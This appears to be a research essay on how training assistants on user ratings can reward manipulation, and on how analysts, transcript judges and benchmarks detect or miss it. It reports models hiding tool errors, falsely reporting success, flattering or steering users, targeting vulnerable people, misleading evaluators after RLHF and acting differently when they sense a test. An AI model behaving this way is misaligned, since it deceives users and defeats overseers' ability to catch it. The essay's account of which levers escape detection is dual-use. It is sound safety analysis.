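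### Knowing about a test and knowing about a rating

Recent models are good at noticing when someone is testing them. Anthropic's newest models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, voice this suspicion more often than its other recent models, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). When Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during automated audits, it linked awareness of being tested to a specific choice by the model in 43% of the transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. These figures appear in cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), which objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how this awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

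Models that notice a test don't necessarily do better on it. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) describes a study by OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, who measured how often six models respected warnings while programming. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57 to 84% of test cases and in 5 to 24% of comparable real work cases, so they sometimes mistook real work for a test. Yet every model respected warnings less often in the test than in real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points.

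The models' guesses about the test's purpose may explain part of this difference. Models that correctly guessed it was about respecting warnings respected them 61.3% of the time. Models that thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in their input respected the warnings 22.8% of the time. The guesses were not assigned at random, so other differences between the attempts may have contributed.

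A planned lever could work worse if the model is wrong about what the rating measures than if it has no idea. Dana's survey asks whether relying on the assistant was good for her. If the model expected to be rated on how much she enjoyed the chats, it might encourage her to come back every evening. She might then decide she had relied on it too much and rate it lower.

Skill at spotting tests is also little evidence of knowledge about ratings. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* explains that newer models notice synthetic data, inconsistent tool responses and obstacles that look designed to provoke a particular behaviour. Dana's conversations contain none of these clues, and recognising the conversations as genuine would not reveal that a survey is due on 1 April.

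### Scripts in the training text

One objection is that planning hardly matters, because a model can imitate sequences from its training text, such as the warnings and rescues in novels or the steps counselling books give for building trust over many sessions. The persuasion experiment with simulated users supports this objection for single conversations, since even a model with no training on the task went through similar stages.

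But a script still has to fit the user and the situation. The script for lowering expectations begins with a gloomy forecast, and it raises the rating only if Dana later gets her deposit back. If the script fits half of the users the model tries it on and makes no difference to the rest, the average reward gap halves, and training needs four times as many ratings to teach it.

A model can improve the fit without planning, by learning to begin the script only when the lease looks favourable. This takes a habit and a reading of the user. The objection is therefore strong for levers that resemble something people often do to one another. It is weaker for holding back good news until an emailed survey, because few books describe that situation. (Car dealers and hotels do sometimes prepare customers for a satisfaction survey, so even here a model may have something to imitate.)

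People disagree in a similar way about how models behave in general. The blogger nostalgebraist (2026), in *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, distinguishes "reward-instilled reflexes" from "flexible reward-pursuit". Many of the bad habits people notice in everyday use look like reflexes, because they continue after the reason for them has gone. For example, even after Claude Opus accepts that a user dislikes work that only appears successful, it will still produce such work.

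In the comments on the post, a researcher who had worked on the experiments with planted beliefs replied that models do adapt to what they think a grader wants. The blogger agreed but said the everyday problems are of a different kind. Another commenter doubted that reflexes can be sharply separated from planning, since a reflex can draw on facts the model has worked out in its reasoning. A lever that responded to enough such facts could be as effective as a planned one.

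In principle, a developer could tell a habit from a plan by changing the rating process. Suppose the assistant asks Dana every Friday what went better, then learns that she has opted out of surveys. If it keeps asking, the question is probably a habit. If it stops, it may have been preparing her for the survey. But a capable model might recognise the change as a test. Højmark and colleagues studied models facing an open choice between a user's preference and a grader's, and found one that sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that.

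## Whether the easily learned levers are the hardest to notice

A company can find out whether Dana's Friday question is a habit or a plan only after somebody notices the question. Whether anybody notices depends on where a lever leaves traces and who looks there.

### Where a lever leaves traces

Evidence of a lever can appear in a single reply, in rates across many replies, in a comparison between kinds of user, or in one user's history over months.

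Anyone who can compare the assistant's reply with the upload log can spot the false message that Dana's application went through from that reply alone. Dana can't make that comparison, and a judge (a person or language model that assesses conversations by reading transcripts) can make it only if the transcript includes the log. "If this helped, tap the heart" is also visible in a single reply, and Dana can see it as well as anyone else can.

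To detect a rise in warm endings, displays of effort or most kinds of praise, someone has to measure how often they occur. A judge has no reason to object to a single "I'm rooting for you!", but counting good wishes before and after an update can reveal the change. An analyst can count them in the logs. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test prompts with a scoring method, can also measure the change if its prompts give the model occasion to say goodbye.

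Targeting becomes visible when someone compares how the assistant treats different users. Dana may notice that the assistant often compliments her, but she can't tell from her own conversations that it is blunt with her neighbour. To detect targeting, a benchmark would need invented users who differ in the trait the assistant responds to.

Attachment, lowered expectations, elicited commitment and a shifted standard show up in one person's history with the assistant. Only Dana was there for all of March, but a shifted standard changes the judgement she would need to notice it. A judge who reads one conversation at a time sees an assistant asking kindly about her sister. An analyst could follow the change by reading Dana's conversations in order, ideally alongside a February record of what she had hoped for.

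### Why ratings might favour unnoticed levers

Suppose a lever raises the rating when the user doesn't notice it and lowers it when they do. The earlier calculation for harm that users discover then applies. With the same illustrative values, a lever that 5% of users notice has a reward gap of 0.29 standard deviations, and one that 30% notice has a gap of 0.06, so learning the more noticeable lever takes about 20 times as many ratings. If more than about 37% of users notice a lever, training makes it rarer. The levers that remain are those most users don't see through, such as the approving replies that participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues found about as objective as disapproving ones.

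Base rates are another reason to expect the easily learned levers to be harder to notice. Training can easily reinforce what a model already does often, and models often compliment, reassure and wish people well because people do so in the text they learned from. Because such remarks are already common, one more compliment doesn't stand out.

The argument assumes that people give lower ratings when they notice a lever. But many people enjoy compliments they know are exaggerated, and the users who gave hearts to replies with "bye" could all see the word. The argument also applies only to people whose ratings enter the reward. Training on ratings doesn't favor levers that a program reading the upload log would miss, unless the program's output also affects the reward.

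### Why an analyst could find them anyway

A company that trains on rated conversations can also analyse them. If replies with a certain behaviour get higher ratings, an analyst who labels the behaviour can measure the difference. Training can start to reinforce the behaviour before the analyst could be confident that the difference is real. But the analyst can also compare replies from before and after the update, which is easier and needs no ratings.

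If training raises a behaviour's rate from $p_0$ to $p_1$, the number of replies to label from each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{7.84\,\left[p_0(1-p_0) + p_1(1-p_1)\right]}{(p_1-p_0)^2}$$

The table applies this to the earlier example, in which the lever raised the reward by 0.2. The third column repeats the estimate of how many rated conversations it takes to tell the lever's effect from chance.

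| Rate before training | Rate after training | Rated conversations needed to learn the lever | Replies to label from each version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45% | 2,200 | 22 |
| 1% | 7% | 20,000 | 160 |
| 0.1% | 0.7% | 196,000 | 1,700 |

If the labeller wrongly flags 5% of the replies that don't use the lever, the last figure rises to about 25,000, which is still a small sample for a popular assistant. By the same formula, about 1,300 replies from each version would have been enough to detect the rise in "bye" from 0.72% to 2.0% at Meta, so that lever was both easy to learn and easy to notice.

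The analyst could have a program compare the frequency of 10,000 phrases in the two versions instead of guessing the word. Each phrase would need much stronger evidence, to avoid a long list of chance differences, but this takes less than four times as many replies as testing a single word.

### What the analyst would miss

A program can count only behaviours that somebody has defined. An assistant could lead Dana to value "feeling heard" over getting interviews without using any fixed wording, and the shift may be spread over forty messages that are each unobjectionable. Language models can suggest behaviours that nobody had thought to label. One did so in the counselling experiment by Baldo and colleagues, but it was told to look only for habits recognisable from one reply. A search could find patterns across weeks only if someone asked for them.

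If the assistant targets particular users, an analyst can miss even a behaviour they have labelled. Suppose an assistant overpraises 10% of each user's letters. Training then raises the rate to 90% for the 2% of users who respond best to flattery, and lowers it to 8.4% for the others, whom flattery irritates. The overall rate is still 10%. An analyst who divided users by the right trait would need only a handful of letters to see the difference, but in the simulations the trait could be as arbitrary as a favourite colour. Even a thousand recorded traits give about 500,000 pairs to check.

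Targeting hides praise well because other users get praise too. It is worse at hiding encouragement to steal, which is a problem whoever receives it. If such replies occur in 2% of conversations, a judge who reads 200 random conversations should find about four. A mild lever that an assistant uses on only a few people is harder to notice.

### Public tests and transcript judges

Williams and colleagues ran three public benchmarks on the models they had trained with simulated users. The first consists of quiz questions with a hint about which answer the user favours. In the second, the model gives feedback on arguments, poems and maths solutions, and the prompt sometimes mentions that the user wrote the work or likes it. In the third, the model completes 400 sentences, 25 times each, and the completions are scored for toxicity.

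Training often left these scores unchanged, even when every simulated user rewarded harmful behaviour. When only 2% of the users in therapy conversations rewarded it, none of the scores differed from the original model's. The quiz questions test whether a model gives in on facts, which has little to do with whether it tells a gambler to buy another ticket. The prompts also contained none of the clues that identified vulnerable users.

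Models trained on additional safety examples scored better on the benchmarks but still encouraged harmful urges in therapy conversations, so a company that relied on the benchmarks would have wrongly concluded that the extra examples had fixed the problem.

A judge did better, but only with open misbehaviour. The researchers asked GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to flag harmful conversations, then examined the ones it hadn't flagged. The unflagged therapy and political conversations were much less harmful than average, but problematic behaviour was still common in the unflagged booking and advice conversations.

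The judge failed on bookings even though it had the information it needed. It could see the tool errors, and it had been told that users could not see them and that hiding an error was an example of deception. But a remark about the weather in New York reads like ordinary advice even to someone who knows that the booking tool is broken. Filtering training data with a judge can therefore remove open lies but leave subtler behaviour.

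The verdict can also depend on what information the judge is given about the user. For milder harms, such as overspending, the model that measured harm counted encouragement as harmful only if notes about the user described them as gullible. The runs in which favourite colour distinguished the two groups had no such notes. Williams and colleagues estimate that even if the assistant had encouraged every vulnerable user in those runs, the measured rate of harm could have reached only about 85%.

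GPT-4o-mini was a modest model even in 2024, so current judges would probably catch more, but only if they had the right conversations to read. Williams and colleagues point out that this kind of check works on conversations like those used in training, which usually only the company has. An outside tester may never write like a user who sets off the behaviour.

### People who were looking for mistakes

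In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied people who were searching for errors, which users like Dana mostly don't do. They trained small models on two tasks, then hired people to check the answers from before and after training. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long text and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students had ten minutes to test it. Both groups earned more money for correct verdicts.

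For the questions about texts, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on users' general choices between chatbot replies. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests for each problem, which imitated how the students checked the programs.

| Task and source of the reward | Wrong verdicts, before and after training | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted, before and after |
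|---|---|---|
| Texts, judgements of similar arguments | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Texts, general choices between replies | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Training barely increased how often the answers were correct, but evaluators approved them 6 to 14 percentage points more often. In the first row, people did worse than chance. Evaluators spent about as long on the trained models' answers as on the earlier ones, so they weren't being lazy.

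The evaluators' comments suggest why they accepted more mistakes. Before training, a model defending a wrong answer often contradicted itself or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, its arguments were consistent, and its invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Its programs were also harder to read, so the students relied on tests they wrote themselves, usually three to five, and wrong programs could pass all of them.

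Looking inside the model didn't help either. Wen and colleagues tried a probe, a small program that reads a model's internal activity. The probe had been nearly perfect at spotting flawed programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write them, but it did little better than guessing on the new models.

Later work has weakened the evidence from these results that training on approval makes mistakes harder to notice. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that the model received only the beginning of each text during training, fewer than 500 of about 5,000 tokens. In 86 to 88% of cases, this wasn't enough to determine the answer. The reward models received none of the text, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

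Chandna and colleagues then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full text. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Its accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, with no sign that it was gaining reward at the expense of correct answers. When they shortened the texts again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most of the failure to improve, but does not fully explain why accuracy fell in the original experiment.

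They did not repeat the part with human evaluators or retrain the programming model. Wen and colleagues defend their design in a reply published with the critique's version on the forum LessWrong, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*. They say that many companies' training software also cuts off long inputs, and that withholding the text from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long source.

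The experiment still shows that when training can't reward the truth, a model with no way to find the right answer can learn to sound correct, and people then accept more of its mistakes. Dana's assistant is in that position when the lease is ambiguous, or when she never shows it the relevant page. Where the facts are available and the reward depends on them, as in the repeated experiment, accuracy may improve instead. Chandna and colleagues nonetheless say that optimising for users' feedback has already led deployed systems to mislead people.

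In the repeated experiment with the original settings, the trained model gave the same letter, always A or always B, in about 98% of its answers. An evaluator who saw only one answer and a persuasive argument could not have known this, but anyone who counted the letters would have seen it immediately. Yet Wen and colleagues had not noticed that even their starting model chose B 88.5% of the time.

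### What people notice about being steered

Two larger studies from 2026 looked at whether people notice an assistant steering them and how they rate the experience. The researchers told the models to steer, so the results can show whether people notice steering, but not whether training on ratings would teach a model to do it.

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book from a large catalogue. A random fifth of the books each person saw were "sponsored". Some participants used a search page that put sponsored books first. Others talked to one of five leading language models, which in some groups had instructions to promote the sponsored books.

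| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Reported noticing any bias |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that promoted sponsored books | 61.2% | 22.3% |
| Chatbot that promoted them and hid its intent | 40.7% | 14.6% |

With the search page, 22.4% of people chose a sponsored book, about the rate expected by chance. With a chatbot that only listed sponsored books first, the share was slightly higher, at 26.8%, so the persuasion mattered far more than the chat format.

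Both shares of people who noticed are below 37%, the level at which noticing would cancel a lever's gain in the earlier illustration. But the less noticeable version also changed fewer choices. Training that rewarded the result would therefore favour the version with the best balance between changing choices and going unnoticed, which might not be the subtlest one.

People who used any of the chatbots rated the experience more highly than those who used the search page, although they were no more confident that the book suited them. This shows that users can be highly satisfied while being heavily steered. It doesn't show that persuasion raised the ratings, since the chatbot that used neutral descriptions was also rated above the search page.

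Another group received a warning that the chatbot would promote some books, and saw a "Sponsored" label on those books. They were better at identifying the promoted books, but 55.5% still chose one, which was not significantly fewer than without the warning.

All participants could keep their book or take a dollar instead, and about a third kept it. When the researchers explained the steering and let them choose again, the share keeping the book fell by only about five percentage points in the groups whose chatbot had promoted sponsored books. If ratings behave similarly, which the study didn't test, even surveying users after full disclosure would correct only part of a lever's effect.

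Analysts did much better than the shoppers. The researchers listed eleven tactics, such as exaggerated praise and personal appeals, and two people used the list to label descriptions of books. Their average agreement was 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. When three language models all agreed on a label, it matched the human labels just as closely.

The hardest tactic to label was describing a book flatly, with agreement of 0.67. It was also one of the most effective. Conversations in which the chatbot gave dull descriptions to the unsponsored books more often than to the sponsored ones were considerably more likely to end with the user choosing a sponsored book. Salvi and colleagues caution that these are correlations, because the models chose their own tactics. A dull description is evidence of this tactic only when someone compares it with the chatbot's descriptions of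 the sponsored books. Similarly, nobody could tell from one blunt reply to Dana's neighbour that the assistant was flattering only Dana.

The other study, Google DeepMind's *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), was larger, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Each considered a question about public policy, investment or health. Some read cards with arguments, and the others talked to Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of moving them towards one side. For half of the people who talked to it, the researchers also instructed it to use manipulative techniques, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

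In the policy conversations, 30.3% of replies contained such a technique when the model had those instructions, compared with 8.8% when it had only the goal. Participants rated the two versions almost equally for helpfulness (4.24 and 4.25 out of 5) and enjoyment (4.09 and 4.08). In the health and investment conversations, they rated the version with manipulative instructions slightly higher on both.

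People rated the more manipulative version of the policy chatbot 3.50 for being balanced and objective, and the other version 3.70. With about 1,200 people in each group, this difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers did not ask directly whether anyone had noticed manipulation, but some participants apparently sensed a difference that their helpfulness ratings didn't reflect. Asking Dana whether the assistant gave her a balanced view might therefore reveal more than asking whether relying on it was good for her.

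More manipulation did not reliably lead to more influence. In the policy conversations, the two versions did not differ significantly in how often they changed people's beliefs or actions, and people were less likely to side with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt. Some crude techniques may therefore be easy to spot but too ineffective to be worth learning.

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find the techniques. It agreed with experts 94.8% of the time on clear examples, but with ordinary people only 57.3% of the time on a set chosen to include borderline cases. On a small sample of those cases, however, experts agreed with the model only slightly more than expected by chance, and with ordinary people even less. Part of the difficulty is therefore that people disagree about what counts as manipulation. An analyst counting excessive praise, for example, has to decide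 how much praise is excessive, and that decision could change the count.

### Learnability against visibility

The easily learned levers tend to be the hardest for raters to notice, but mostly not for an analyst with the logs, who can count compliments and goodbyes and compare reported successes with what the tools did. Attachment and a shifted standard are harder for the analyst to see, but they are probably not the easiest levers to learn. Targeting is the main exception, because models learned it readily in simulated training and an analyst can easily overlook it, especially when the behaviour is mild.

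| Lever | How easily ratings could teach it | Where it shows | Who could notice it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement and praise | Easily | Rates across replies; extreme cases in one reply | Often not the rater; an analyst who can define "too much" |
| Warm ending | Easily | Rates across replies | An analyst, with a simple count |
| Visible effort | Probably easily | Rates across replies | An analyst, though useful detail looks similar |
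| Hidden failure | Easily if the model often fails and users can't check | One reply, next to the tool log | A program with the log; talking users out of a task is harder to spot |
| Reminders of past help | Uncertain, since no gain is visible so far | Rates across replies and one user's history | The rater and an analyst |
| Lowered expectations | With difficulty, unless the model follows a script | One user's history | An analyst who compares forecasts with results |
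| Elicited commitment | Uncertain | One user's history | The rater and an analyst, if the same question keeps returning |
| Attachment | Plausibly, through small habits | One user's history | An analyst can see use grow, but not easily whether it is harmful |
| Shifted standard | Plausibly, through small habits | One user's history | Hardly anyone without a record of what the user first wanted |
| Steering who rates and when | Easily if unrated failures cost nothing | One reply, or a comparison of rated and unrated work | The rater sees open requests; an analyst can see missing ratings |
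| Targeting, with any lever | Easily in simulations | A comparison between kinds of user | An analyst who compares the right groups; benchmarks can miss it entirely |
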